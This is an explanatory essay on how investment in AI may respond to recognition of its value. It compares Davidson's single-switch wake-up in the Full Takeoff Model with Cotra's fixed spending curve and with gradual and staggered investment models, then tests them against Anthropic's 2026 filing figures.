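# Does the economy recognise AI all at once? Single-switch, gradual and staggered models of AI spending

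## What does it mean for the economy to recognise AI, and why do forecasts depend on it?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, recognition is the change in beliefs about AI's value that leads those with money, mainly technology companies, investors, chip makers and governments, to spend much more on it. Their spending buys the chips used to train AI systems and pays the researchers who improve chips and training methods. To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, forecasters therefore have to guess how fast spending will grow. Some assume that the whole world recognises AI's value at about the same moment and that spending grows much faster from then on. Others assume that spending grows smoothly, with no such turning point.

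*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the most fully worked-out version of the first assumption. Its Full Takeoff Model simulates AI progress, automation and economic growth. Tom Davidson designed the model to estimate the time between AI that matters a good deal to the economy and AI that can do all of the economy's thinking work.

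### Takeoff and effective compute

Forecasters call that transition takeoff. Davidson measures its duration as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes diagnosing a leak as a plumber but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they prioritised it.

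The 20% starting line is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson admits. A few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could get AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. But the dollar value of 20% is easy to estimate. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so a fifth of that work is worth around $10 trillion a year.

To put dates on takeoff, Davidson needs a yardstick for how much harder the second kind of AI is to build than the first. He uses effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The adjustment works as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it: a better algorithm lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a developer who halves the requirement has in effect doubled the computation at hand. Effective compute is the product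 of three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Recognition increases spending on training runs directly, because people who think AI is worth more will pay for bigger runs. It affects chips and algorithms more slowly, through their research budgets.

The effective compute gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 10,000 times more, though he acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times more computation than training its predecessor, GPT-2. He has a hunch that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggest about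 two. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

Takeoff duration is then roughly the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. Davidson ran the simulation thousands of times with varied inputs. The median duration was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The later *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.

### Why the growth rates add

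The speed of crossing depends on how fast each of the three factors grows, and the arithmetic is easiest with continuous growth rates. A quantity with continuous growth rate g grows by a factor of exp(g × years). At 40% it grows by exp(0.4), or 1.49, in a year, which a newspaper would report as 49% growth. The advantage is that multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. Since effective compute is a product of three factors, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

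g(effective compute) = g(dollars spent) + g(computation per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30%, computation per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These are continuous rates, so they can be added. The sum is 110%, and exp(1.1) is about 3, so effective compute triples every year. The equivalent ordinary yearly percentages, 35%, 49% and 49%, can't be added this way, because they sum to 133% while the true yearly increase is 200%. Growth of six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, corresponds to an exponent of 13.8, which at 1.1 per year takes just under 13 years.

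The same sum shows how much of recent progress came from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times. As continuous rates these are 125% and 40%. Together they imply that training computation grows about fivefold a year, which matches Epoch AI's direct measurement. For the third factor, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put efficiency gains at roughly three to four times a year, or 110% to 140%. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in raw computation and somewhat over two fifths of the growth in effective compute, so a large error in forecasting spending will cause a large error in forecasting the speed of AI progress.

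### Why a forecast needs an assumption about recognition

Davidson thought AI spending had no settled trend that forecasters could extend, because investment was far below what he believed AI could earn. He put investment in AI hardware and software in the tens of billions of dollars. The *Takeoff speeds report* breaks this down into an AI chip market of perhaps $20 billion, a few billion on research into AI chips, and $10 billion to $100 billion on the people who write AI software. He thought that well before AI systems could do every cognitive task, they might add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, about a thousand times the amount invested.

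Anyone who accepts that ratio is in an awkward position. Extending the modest growth of the past means supposing that investors will go on overlooking the prize even while AI becomes able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Yet in 2023 they were plainly not spending as if they expected tens of trillions. So spending has to speed up at some point, and the forecaster has to say when. (Some of that has since happened: by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.)

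Recognition here means acting on AI's value, not just being aware of it. Davidson grants that governments, chip makers and investors already knew AI was strategically important, but says their actions implied far too low a value. He argues that the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies and the military will change course at the latest when AI produces trillions of dollars of value, and probably much earlier, when impressive demonstrations make its potential obvious. The extra money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders impressed by the demonstrations, but he models neither route in detail. In the Full Takeoff Model, everyone "wakes up" on one date, and Davidson calls the model's assumptions about investment before and after that date "hacky".

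A hundredfold rise in spending on the largest training run would by itself cover two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's best-guess gap. If the rise comes after AI passes the 20% mark, it shortens takeoff. If it comes earlier, AI reaches the 20% mark sooner, but there is less room to speed up the rest of takeoff by raising spending. The same total spending can therefore lead to an early, slower takeoff or a later, faster one.

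### The earlier alternative: a fixed curve

Davidson was extending Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. Its forecast had no recognition event. Cotra used analogies with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Then she projected when a developer could afford it. In her model, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, a continuous rate of 28% a year, until it reaches 1% of US GDP. After that it grows at 3% a year, in step with the economy.

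*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar, sets out the reasoning behind the curve, with page references. Cotra starts from a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. From the cash that large technology companies hold and what they could borrow, she concludes that by 2040 one of them could spend $100 billion on the computation for a single run. Spending would have to double about every two years to reach that level. In the model she uses a slightly more cautious doubling time of 2.5 years, which gives $64 billion in 2040. She draws on the Manhattan and Apollo projects for the ceiling, each of which cost more than 1% of a year's US GDP in total.

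Cotra assumes that the prospect of transformative AI gives companies an enormous incentive to spend, but her spending curve has no date on which that incentive takes hold and no link between spending and what AI can do. Spending in 2035 is the same whether the systems of 2034 were a disappointment or had automated a tenth of all office work. Her curve also starts with fast growth that later slows, whereas Davidson's starts slowly and then speeds up. To reach $1 billion by 2025 in Cotra's forecast, spending had to double about every six months in the early 2020s.

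In Cotra's best guess, the other two factors also grow at about 28% a year. The three rates add up to 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so a takeoff that spans four orders of magnitude takes 11 years. Once spending hits its ceiling, the sum falls to 59% and the same takeoff takes more than 15 years.

Hadshar's comparison shows how much a forecast can depend on the growth rate of spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Putting that figure and their views on chips and algorithms into Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to around 2090. Among the inputs Hadshar could compare, the doubling time of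 spending contributed most to the difference. The superforecasters expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but estimates published by 2023 already exceeded that.

There is a case for caring less about spending, because the forecasts were clearly further off on algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on willingness to spend, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year and it improved by about 200%. Still, the verdict on spending looks generous, since Epoch AI's current figure for growth in training costs is 3.5 times a year, far above the 1.32 times a year in the Bio Anchors curve after 2025.

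### Three shapes of recognition

Forecasters who want spending to depend on AI, and not only on the calendar, have three broad options.

- Under a single switch, spending growth changes from a slow rate to a fast one at a single moment for everyone.
- Under a gradual response, spending rises continuously with AI's demonstrated or expected value.
- Under staggered recognition, the change in beliefs reaches different groups of spenders at different dates.

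These are claims about beliefs and money, which are easy to confuse with claims about the technology. AI's capability, beliefs about its value, and spending on it can each change suddenly or gradually, and they need not change at the same pace. In Davidson's model, capability improves continuously with effective compute, while the growth of spending changes abruptly. He gives only about a 6% chance to a big jump in capability around the human level, which he defines as more than ten years of earlier progress arriving at once. He still expects takeoff to be quick, because continuous progress can be very fast.

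Investors' beliefs about AI can lag far behind what it can do. Cotra guessed that the most expensive training runs would go into models their owners had not released, in which case outside investors would be judging AI by older systems. Beliefs can also change suddenly when capability has not, because one striking demonstration may persuade people of something that had been true for a while. Davidson distinguishes takeoff in capability, meaning what AI could do, from takeoff in impact, meaning what firms and governments actually use it for. Regulation, caution and the work of reorganising an office can delay impact for years. Profits depend on impact, so investors who wait for them may recognise AI years later than those persuaded by a demonstration of capability.

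Spending need not follow belief at once either. Once a company's directors are convinced, it still has to find sites, power and chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Even when spending changes suddenly, its effects may be gradual. In Davidson's model, for example, progress in chip research depends on all the research spending accumulated so far. If growth in annual spending jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in the accumulated total would take about eight years to pass 10%.

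## How does the Full Takeoff Model turn recognition into a single switch?

The Full Takeoff Model moves through time in small steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts that into the share of cognitive tasks AI could do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run equivalent to 10^32 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and 10^36 operations produce AI that can do all of them. Wake-up is the step at which the share of tasks AI could do passes a threshold and the various kinds of AI spending switch from one set of growth rates to another.

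### Growth before wake-up

Two of the early growth rates continue trends from when Davidson built the model. Spending on hardware research grows by about 4% a year (all rates here are continuous), as spending on semiconductor research did between 2000 and 2020 after inflation. Spending on software research grows by about 20% a year. That figure is less certain, because the *Takeoff speeds report* derives it from growth in the number of people publishing on computer vision between 2012 and 2020. The same method gave 36% for language processing and 42% for machine learning on graphs, and Davidson suspected that all three were too high.

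The *Takeoff speeds report* has spending on the largest training run rising 400-fold in eight years, from about $10 million for PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, to about $4 billion in 2030. That is 75% a year, continuously compounded. Spending on graphics chips grows only about fivefold over the same period, or 20% a year. The largest run's share of the world's computation therefore rises about 80-fold, which uses up nearly two orders of magnitude of the room for scale-up. After 2030 the model holds this share constant until wake-up, so the largest run grows only as fast as the world's supply of computation.

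In the model's slow period, spending on the largest training run therefore grows slowly only after 2030. Wake-up in 2027 would raise that growth modestly, from roughly 75% a year to the model's fast rate of 97%, whereas wake-up in 2034 would raise it from about 20%.

### The trigger

Davidson sets the threshold at 6% of cognitive tasks. He calls this his current best guess and doesn't derive it from anything. His earlier post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023) puts the value of automating 6% of cognitive tasks at about $3 trillion a year.

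To count, AI must be able to automate the tasks "readily". This means that reorganising work to use it must be profitable, and that there must be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone doing the work. In the simulations, the computing power condition rarely causes a delay.

Written as a rule, with A(t) for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate at time t:

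T = the first time at which A(t) ≥ 6%

growth rate of spending = slow rate if t < T, fast rate if t ≥ T, until spending reaches its ceiling

Each kind of spending has its own slow and fast rates, but the model is a single switch because every kind changes from slow to fast at the same date, T. A chip designer in California, a ministry in Beijing and a pension fund in Oslo all switch to their fast rates in the same step of the simulation.

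The threshold depends on what AI could do, not on its revenue, so AI able to do 6% of the world's cognitive work would flip the switch even if hardly anyone had bought it yet. The model also allows no delay between capability and belief, or between belief and a faster rate of spending. Because AI in the simulation only improves, the switch never flips back, so the model can't produce a bust in which investors lose faith after a disappointing year.

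With these settings, wake-up always comes before takeoff, since AI passes 6% on its way to 20%. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes this order as very likely but not certain. On a naive calculation, automating 20% of cognitive tasks frees workers to do more of the other 80%, raising world output by a quarter, or about $20 trillion a year. It would be surprising if nobody had noticed AI's economic value by then.

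Spending also affects when the switch flips. A bigger training run produces more capable AI, which brings the 6% mark closer. The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions this as a possible reason not to scale up early, since bigger runs might cause wake-up and leave less time for safety work.

### Growth after wake-up

The central guesses, next to the rates they replace, are:

| What grows | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
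|---|---|---|
| World production of chips for AI | about 20% a year to 2030 | 22% |
| Largest run's share of the world's computation | about 55% to 2030, then no growth | about 75% until it reaches its ceiling |
| Spending on the largest run (the two rows above added together) | about 75% to 2030, then in step with the world's computation | 97%, later 22% |
| Real spending on hardware research | 4% | 17% |
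| Real spending on software research | 20% | 25% |

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip production, Davidson looked at industries that were expanding about as fast as they could. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced chips, grew at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% in the last two of those years. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45%. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow at 14% to 35%. Davidson used a range of 15% to 30% for TSMC, lowered the munitions range to 20% to 30% and the factory range to 10% to 25%, and averaged the three midpoints to get 22%. He would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

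The 17% growth rate for hardware research is also based on past examples. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew at 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research budgets grew at 19% a year at the chip designer Nvidia and at 17% at ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on chips. The rate for software research is higher because it starts from a smaller base and was already growing at about 20% a year.

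These figures cover only human labour and ordinary equipment. Research by AI systems multiplies their effect, so if people double the research effort and AI doubles it again, the total rises fourfold. After wake-up, the model also assigns a fast-growing share of the world's computation to AI systems that do research, up to about 20% for software. Finally, automation makes the world economy grow faster, and spending on training runs grows with it. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in that spending rises by four percentage points.

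In the table, chip production and software research grow almost as fast before wake-up as after it. The main effects of wake-up are to quadruple the growth rate of hardware research and, if it comes after 2030, to let the largest training run take a rapidly rising share of the world's chips.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives inconsistent figures for two inputs, one of which is the growth rate of that share. In one place Davidson guesses that the share will rise by an order of magnitude roughly every two years, or about 110% a year. In his summing-up he uses 75%, and adding the 22% for chip production gives the 97% in the table. The model appears to use the lower figure. Davidson's summary gives 72%, and his estimate that effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year also fits a figure in the seventies. The summary describes 72% as tripling every year, but a continuous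 rate of 72% only doubles the share. Perhaps he was thinking of total spending on the run, which at 97% grows by a factor of 2.6.

Even 110% a year would be slower than the growth between 2012 and 2018, when Davidson roughly estimated that the share of AI chips used in a single run grew 150% a year. He expected slower growth after wake-up, despite far more money, because he thought it would be much harder to make very large numbers of chips work together on one run. He could imagine rates as low as 55% or as high as 450%.

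### The ceilings

Growth at the fast rates can't go on indefinitely, so the model sets limits. The largest run can use at most about 10% of the world's computation for a year, for example by using 30% of all computing power for four months.

Total spending on chips for AI also has a ceiling, the other input on which the *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent. The report gives the limit as 10% of world output, but follows this with the question "Why 30%?" and uses 30% in two later calculations. The reasoning starts from wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI came to do the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. Davidson cuts this to 10% because running AI involves other costs and because AI labour may be cheaper than human labour. The model uses 10%, and a tenth of the world's computation multiplied by a tenth of world output is 1%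 of world output. This is the ceiling on the largest run in Davidson's summary, and it would have been 3% if the model had used 30%.

The report and its summary also give different ceilings for spending on hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion, while the summary says the model stops at 1%. Spending that starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year would take about 20 years to reach the higher limit and 15 to reach the lower, so neither is likely to matter in the first decade after wake-up.

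Suppose the largest run costs $4 billion at wake-up and its share of the world's computation can still rise tenfold, which is roughly the model's median for 2030. At 75% a year, the share reaches its ceiling in about three years, when the run costs almost $80 billion. After that, spending can grow only as fast as chip production, at 22% a year, and takes more than another decade to reach 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. In most of the simulations, AI can do every cognitive task before runs get that expensive.

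### Faster growth without a jump

At wake-up, when the world grasps what AI is worth, spending starts to grow faster but doesn't jump to a new level. If spending on hardware research is $70 billion at that point, it reaches $73 billion after a year at the old 4% growth rate, or $83 billion at the new 17% rate. After five years, it reaches $85 billion at the old rate or $164 billion at the new one.

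Davidson worried that this was too conservative for hardware research, because a government or chip company that suddenly saw trillions of dollars at stake might double its research budget at once. The accumulated research spending that drives chip progress grows each year by the ratio of that year's spending to the existing total. When spending has grown at 5% for a long time, this ratio is also about 5%. Doubling the budget would immediately raise it to 10%, which would take about eight years through faster annual growth alone.

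The difference is large because the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that each doubling of accumulated research brings 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. Computation per dollar therefore grows at 26% a year if accumulated research grows at 5%, and at 52% if it grows at 10%. Doubling the budget would achieve somewhat less than this, since twice as many researchers would duplicate some of each other's work.

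Davidson thought it plausible that annual research spending would suddenly more than double and then grow more slowly. But he wasn't sure the field could use so much money well so quickly, and his 17% was meant to describe research effort adjusted for quality, which doesn't double just because the budget does. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that newcomers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, especially on hardware.

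### Why Davidson expected spending to speed up

The case for wake-up starts from the gap between what AI could earn and what the world was investing in it. Even if Davidson's estimate of AI's potential was several times too high, investors were missing a lot of profitable opportunities.

Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to make people recognise AI's economic potential long before the revenue arrived. Anyone who sees an AI system do a week of an accountant's work can estimate the value of automating accounting by multiplying by the number of accountants. The trigger for wake-up therefore depends on what AI could readily automate, which gives an earlier date than a trigger based on revenue would.

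From that point on, he thought, spending would rise as quickly as it could until it reached trillions of dollars a year, limited by how fast the world could design and manufacture chips and hardly at all by willingness to pay. This is why he calibrated the fast rates on wartime factories and the space race, where money was plentiful and output took time to catch up. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* explains why the money should reach research too. Someone about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run could save half of it if chips were twice as good for the price. Research that achieved this would therefore be worth up to $500 billion to them, compared with the $70 billion the whole semiconductor industry was spending.

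This is a good argument that spending would have to accelerate, and it gives some idea of how fast it could grow. It offers much less support for a single date of recognition. A demonstration that convinces the head of a cloud company may not convince a finance ministry, and the argument would still hold if they were convinced in different years.

### Objections and concessions

When the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2023, he objected that wake-up was a gradual process that had already begun and would intensify. He took the single wake-up date to be a modelling convenience. He wasn't sure whether the world had already passed the point Davidson had in mind. ChatGPT had made investors enthusiastic, but Davidson's comparisons were with countries at war, and AI funding had not reached that level.

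Davidson's own wording leaves some room for actors to recognise AI's potential at different times. Answering readers' questions about the model, he described wake-up as the point at which enough significant actors have recognised it. Some of them may have done so years earlier, with T marking when their combined effect starts to show in total spending. But the equations don't reflect this. If a third of the eventual spenders had already woken up, their spending should already be growing faster, yet in the model spending growth doesn't change until T.

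The model's own assumptions are a reason to expect some groups to recognise AI's value before others. In the model, AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so when AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of those in research. People at AI companies would then see strong evidence of AI's value in their own work well before AI could do 6% of tasks in the economy as a whole.

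How many people need to recognise AI's potential also depends on the kind of spending. Doubling the world's chip output takes thousands of suppliers, who all need reasons to expand. Raising one training run's share of existing output might take a single determined buyer. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario that hardly depends on what the rest of the world believes, in which a company buys most of a year's production from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a system with 100 times more computation than any before it.

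One reader raised a second objection, asking Davidson whether falling prices and unemployment might weaken the incentive to invest as AI automated more work. He replied that the model does allow for falling prices. If AI multiplied the supply of therapy by 100, therapy would become cheaper, so the value of the industry would rise by much less than 100 times. But he conceded that leaving out firms' incentives was a significant weakness. Nobody in the model weighs costs against future profits when choosing how much to invest. Epoch AI was already working on a model in which investors do, which appeared as *GATE* (2025).

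Davidson also explained how this could make the forecast badly wrong. AI firms might create enormous value but keep little of it, because competition passes the gains on to customers. They might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many important actors had woken up. That limit is 200 times lower than the model's $1 trillion, a shortfall of 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is more than half of his best-guess effective compute gap. Better chips and algorithms would have to make up the difference, which would take years longer.

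The term "wake-up" covers both recognising AI's value and spending more on it. An investor can be convinced that AI will transform the economy and still decline to fund it because the returns will go to someone else. In the Full Takeoff Model, however, anyone who recognises AI's value starts spending more.

### The forecast and what came after

The model calculates the wake-up date in each simulation, based on how fast AI improves and how much effective compute it takes to automate 6% of tasks. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, which produced a wide range of dates. According to Alexander, the central estimate was around 2034. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043 in Davidson's summary and 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, so the typical simulation left about a decade between wake-up and full automation.

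Two features of the set-up affected these results. Davidson redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy's tasks, or more than 5% of those in research. This was a sensible check against the AI of 2022, but it meant that wake-up was still to come in every simulation he kept. He also strongly correlated the growth rates of the different kinds of spending, so when software research grew quickly in a simulation, hardware research and training runs tended to as well. The groups of spenders therefore woke up on the same day and then increased their spending at similar rates. Davidson suspected that he had set the correlations between inputs too high, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

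In 2023 Alexander thought that 2034 was far too late, and spending since then supports his view. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing at about 125% a year, well above the 97% that the model assumes for the years after wake-up. The *Takeoff speeds report* put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited projections of fifteenfold growth by 2030, which would make it $300 billion. Capital expenditure on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so if just a third of it went on chips, the market would pass $300 billion four years early. Higher chip prices explain some of the difference. Davidson's 22% a year is growth in the number of chips produced, and he deliberately ignored the possibility that buyers would bid up prices.

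It is less clear that any of this amounts to a switch. Spending on the largest training runs was also growing very fast in the 2010s, so fast growth today doesn't show that the growth rate changed at a particular moment. The trigger is just as hard to check. AI may have become able to readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks years earlier than Davidson forecast. He would then have been wrong about the speed of AI progress, but could still be right about how investors respond to it. If the money instead started to flow while AI was well short of 6%, the rule itself is wrong. Telling which happened would require measuring how much of the world's cognitive work AI could readily automate, which Davidson acknowledged from the start would be hard.

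## What replaces the switch if spending follows demonstrated value?

Nobody can directly measure how much of the world's cognitive work AI could readily automate, but AI companies count their revenue every month. The simplest gradual response makes spending depend on revenue and has no threshold. Let R be yearly revenue from AI and S yearly spending on it. Investors want to spend some multiple m of revenue, which gives a desired level of spending:

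S* = m × R

They can't reach it at once, because it takes time to find sites, order chips and hire people. Instead they keep closing part of the gap between what they spend and what they would like to spend:

dS/dt = λ(S* − S)

Here dS/dt is the rate at which yearly spending changes, and λ (lambda) measures how quickly investors adjust. Economists call this kind of model partial adjustment. If desired spending stayed constant and λ were 0.5, actual spending would close 39% of the gap between the two in the first year and 39% of the remainder in the second. The average delay would be 1/λ, or two years, about as long as it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre.

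Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of spending = λ(S*/S − 1)

Unlike the wake-up rule, partial adjustment allows any growth rate, depending on how far spending is from the desired level. If spending is above that level, it falls, so partial adjustment can produce a bust.

### When revenue grows steadily

Suppose revenue grows at a continuous rate g. Desired spending then grows at g too, so investors are chasing a moving target. Wherever spending starts, it settles into growing at the same rate as revenue. Setting the growth rate above equal to g and rearranging gives

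S/S* = λ/(λ + g)

With λ = 0.5 and g = 1, so that revenue grows 2.7-fold a year, spending stays at a third of the desired level for as long as that growth continues. The table shows other cases with λ = 0.5.

| Growth rate of revenue | Actual spending as a share of desired spending | Years since desired spending was at today's actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 250% | 17% | 0.7 |

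The faster value grows, the further spending lags behind it in dollars. The delay falls from 1.7 to 0.7 years in the table, but revenue grows by much more during that time.

Davidson took low investment as a sign that the world had not yet recognised AI's value. Partial adjustment could also explain some of the shortfall, since investors who fully believe in AI may still be spending only a third or a sixth of what they would like to. But a factor of three or six is much smaller than the thousandfold gap he described.

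Under this rule, spending can also keep rising after revenue stops growing. Suppose revenue has been growing at 100% a year and spending is at a third of the desired level when revenue growth stops. Spending still rises by 79% over the next year and by 27% in the year after, because investors are catching up to the level they want. They make cuts only if revenue falls by more than two thirds or if they lower m, the multiple of revenue that they want to spend.

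### Learning what AI is worth

There is no reason for m to stay fixed. Investors who expect today's revenue to grow enormously will want to spend more per dollar of it than those who think it is a fad, and both groups change their minds as results come in.

Richard Jensen's *Adoption and Diffusion of an Innovation of Uncertain Profitability* (1982) sets out a standard economic model of this kind of learning. A firm starts with some probability that a new technology is profitable. Each period it receives a piece of news and updates that probability by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much likelier the news would be if the technology were profitable than if it weren't.

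Suppose an investor gives AI a 10% chance of being hugely valuable, or odds of 1 to 9. Each quarter brings good or bad results, and good results are twice as likely if AI is that valuable. Each good quarter doubles the odds and each bad one halves them. Six good quarters in a row raise the investor's probability from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%. The probability changes fastest near 50%, where the investor is most undecided. If m rises in proportion to this probability, desired spending also rises smoothly, without any threshold.

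How soon people are convinced depends heavily on their initial belief. Someone who starts at 10% needs four good quarters to pass 50%, while someone who starts at 1% needs seven, so the second person is convinced nine months later even though both see the same news and reason in the same way. Jensen used such differences in initial beliefs to explain why a new technology spreads through an industry gradually.

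Real investors watch one another as well as the results. If each treats the others' enthusiasm as new evidence, they will all count the same good quarter several times. Their confidence could then rise faster than the results justify, and later fall just as fast.

### Waiting, then committing all at once

A single firm's spending may change abruptly even when beliefs change smoothly. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm can't undo an investment and can learn more by delaying it, the option to wait has value. Investing uses up that option, so the firm should hold off until the expected profit is well above zero.

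Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres that it couldn't resell. The data centres will earn $180 billion in today's money if AI is hugely valuable and $40 billion if it isn't. Building them has a positive expected profit once the company thinks the probability that AI is hugely valuable is above 43%. With the beliefs in the example above, the probability reaches 47% after the third good quarter, which makes the expected profit $6 billion.

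But suppose the company can also wait for further results, and that each quarter of delay reduces the project's value by a tenth because rivals win customers. At a probability of 64%, building at once is worth $30 billion on average. Waiting until the probability reaches 78%, and not building if it never does, is worth $32 billion, because the company avoids some of the cases in which it would have lost $60 billion. It therefore waits. At 78%, building is worth $49 billion and waiting for 88% is worth $44 billion, so it builds. Its spending jumps from nothing to $100 billion in one step, even though its estimate of the probability has risen steadily for five quarters.

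Competition shortens the wait. If each quarter of delay reduced the project's value by 15%, the company would build at 64%. Being able to build in stages also shortens the wait, because a firm that can stop halfway has less to lose by starting.

For any one firm, this looks like a single switch. But firms with different initial beliefs, costs and rivals will commit at different dates, so the separate jumps of many firms add up to a fairly smooth rise. Total spending jumps only if the firms that control much of it are close to their thresholds when the same news arrives. That is more plausible in AI than in most industries because AI has so few large buyers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tracker of signed contracts for AI computing, attributes nearly nine tenths of the total to two companies, so one board's decision can visibly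 change it.

### Anthropic: payments near revenue, promises far above it

Those two companies are also the best available test of whether spending follows revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its 2 November filing reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 250% a year. The filing also lists about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion, calculated as four times the third-quarter figure.

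The ratio makes spending look far ahead of revenue because it compares many years of payments with one year of income. Rijo explains that the payments stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current annual revenue. But they probably won't be even, because one of the large supply agreements, according to the investor site inter.capital, provides chips from 2027 to 2031. If everything after the first year fell due within five years, Anthropic would owe around $165 billion a year, or 2.4 times its current revenue. The total may also be too low, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside it.

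The partial-adjustment rule is about yearly spending, so the near-term figures are a fairer test. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion of its commitments in the next 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is almost exactly its annualised revenue, and its third-quarter operating expenses of $17.5 billion were also close to revenue for the quarter. Its current spending is therefore consistent with a rule in which spending follows revenue. Its longer commitments make sense only if it expects revenue to keep growing, or at least to last.

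These figures aren't enough to determine how quickly Anthropic adjusts its spending. A company whose revenue grows at 250% a year and that spends as much as it earns might want to spend six times its revenue but adjust slowly (λ = 0.5), or want to spend 2.25 times its revenue and adjust fast (λ = 2). Telling these cases apart requires seeing how soon spending responds when revenue growth changes.

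Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Partial adjustment predicts that spending should rise relative to revenue when revenue growth slows, because spending is still catching up. Costs, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, did rise a little, from 81% of revenue to 85%. But the company blames the price of computing rented at short notice, and one quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

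Anthropic also didn't cut its commitments. Its planned payments to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the filing a week apart. If spending responded gradually, we wouldn't expect cuts here anyway, since 47% growth in a quarter still compounds to more than a fourfold increase in a year.

The accounts also show that flexibility costs extra. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term computing, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. One of its contracts, for $1.25 billion a month of computing from SpaceX, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. By contrast, AIStockWire counts $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, although Anthropic can end the main ones if a supplier seriously breaches them. A firm waiting for better information would pay extra for short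 contracts, then switch to long ones once it was convinced. Anthropic is moving towards long contracts, but a chip shortage would also make short-term computing expensive and long contracts attractive.

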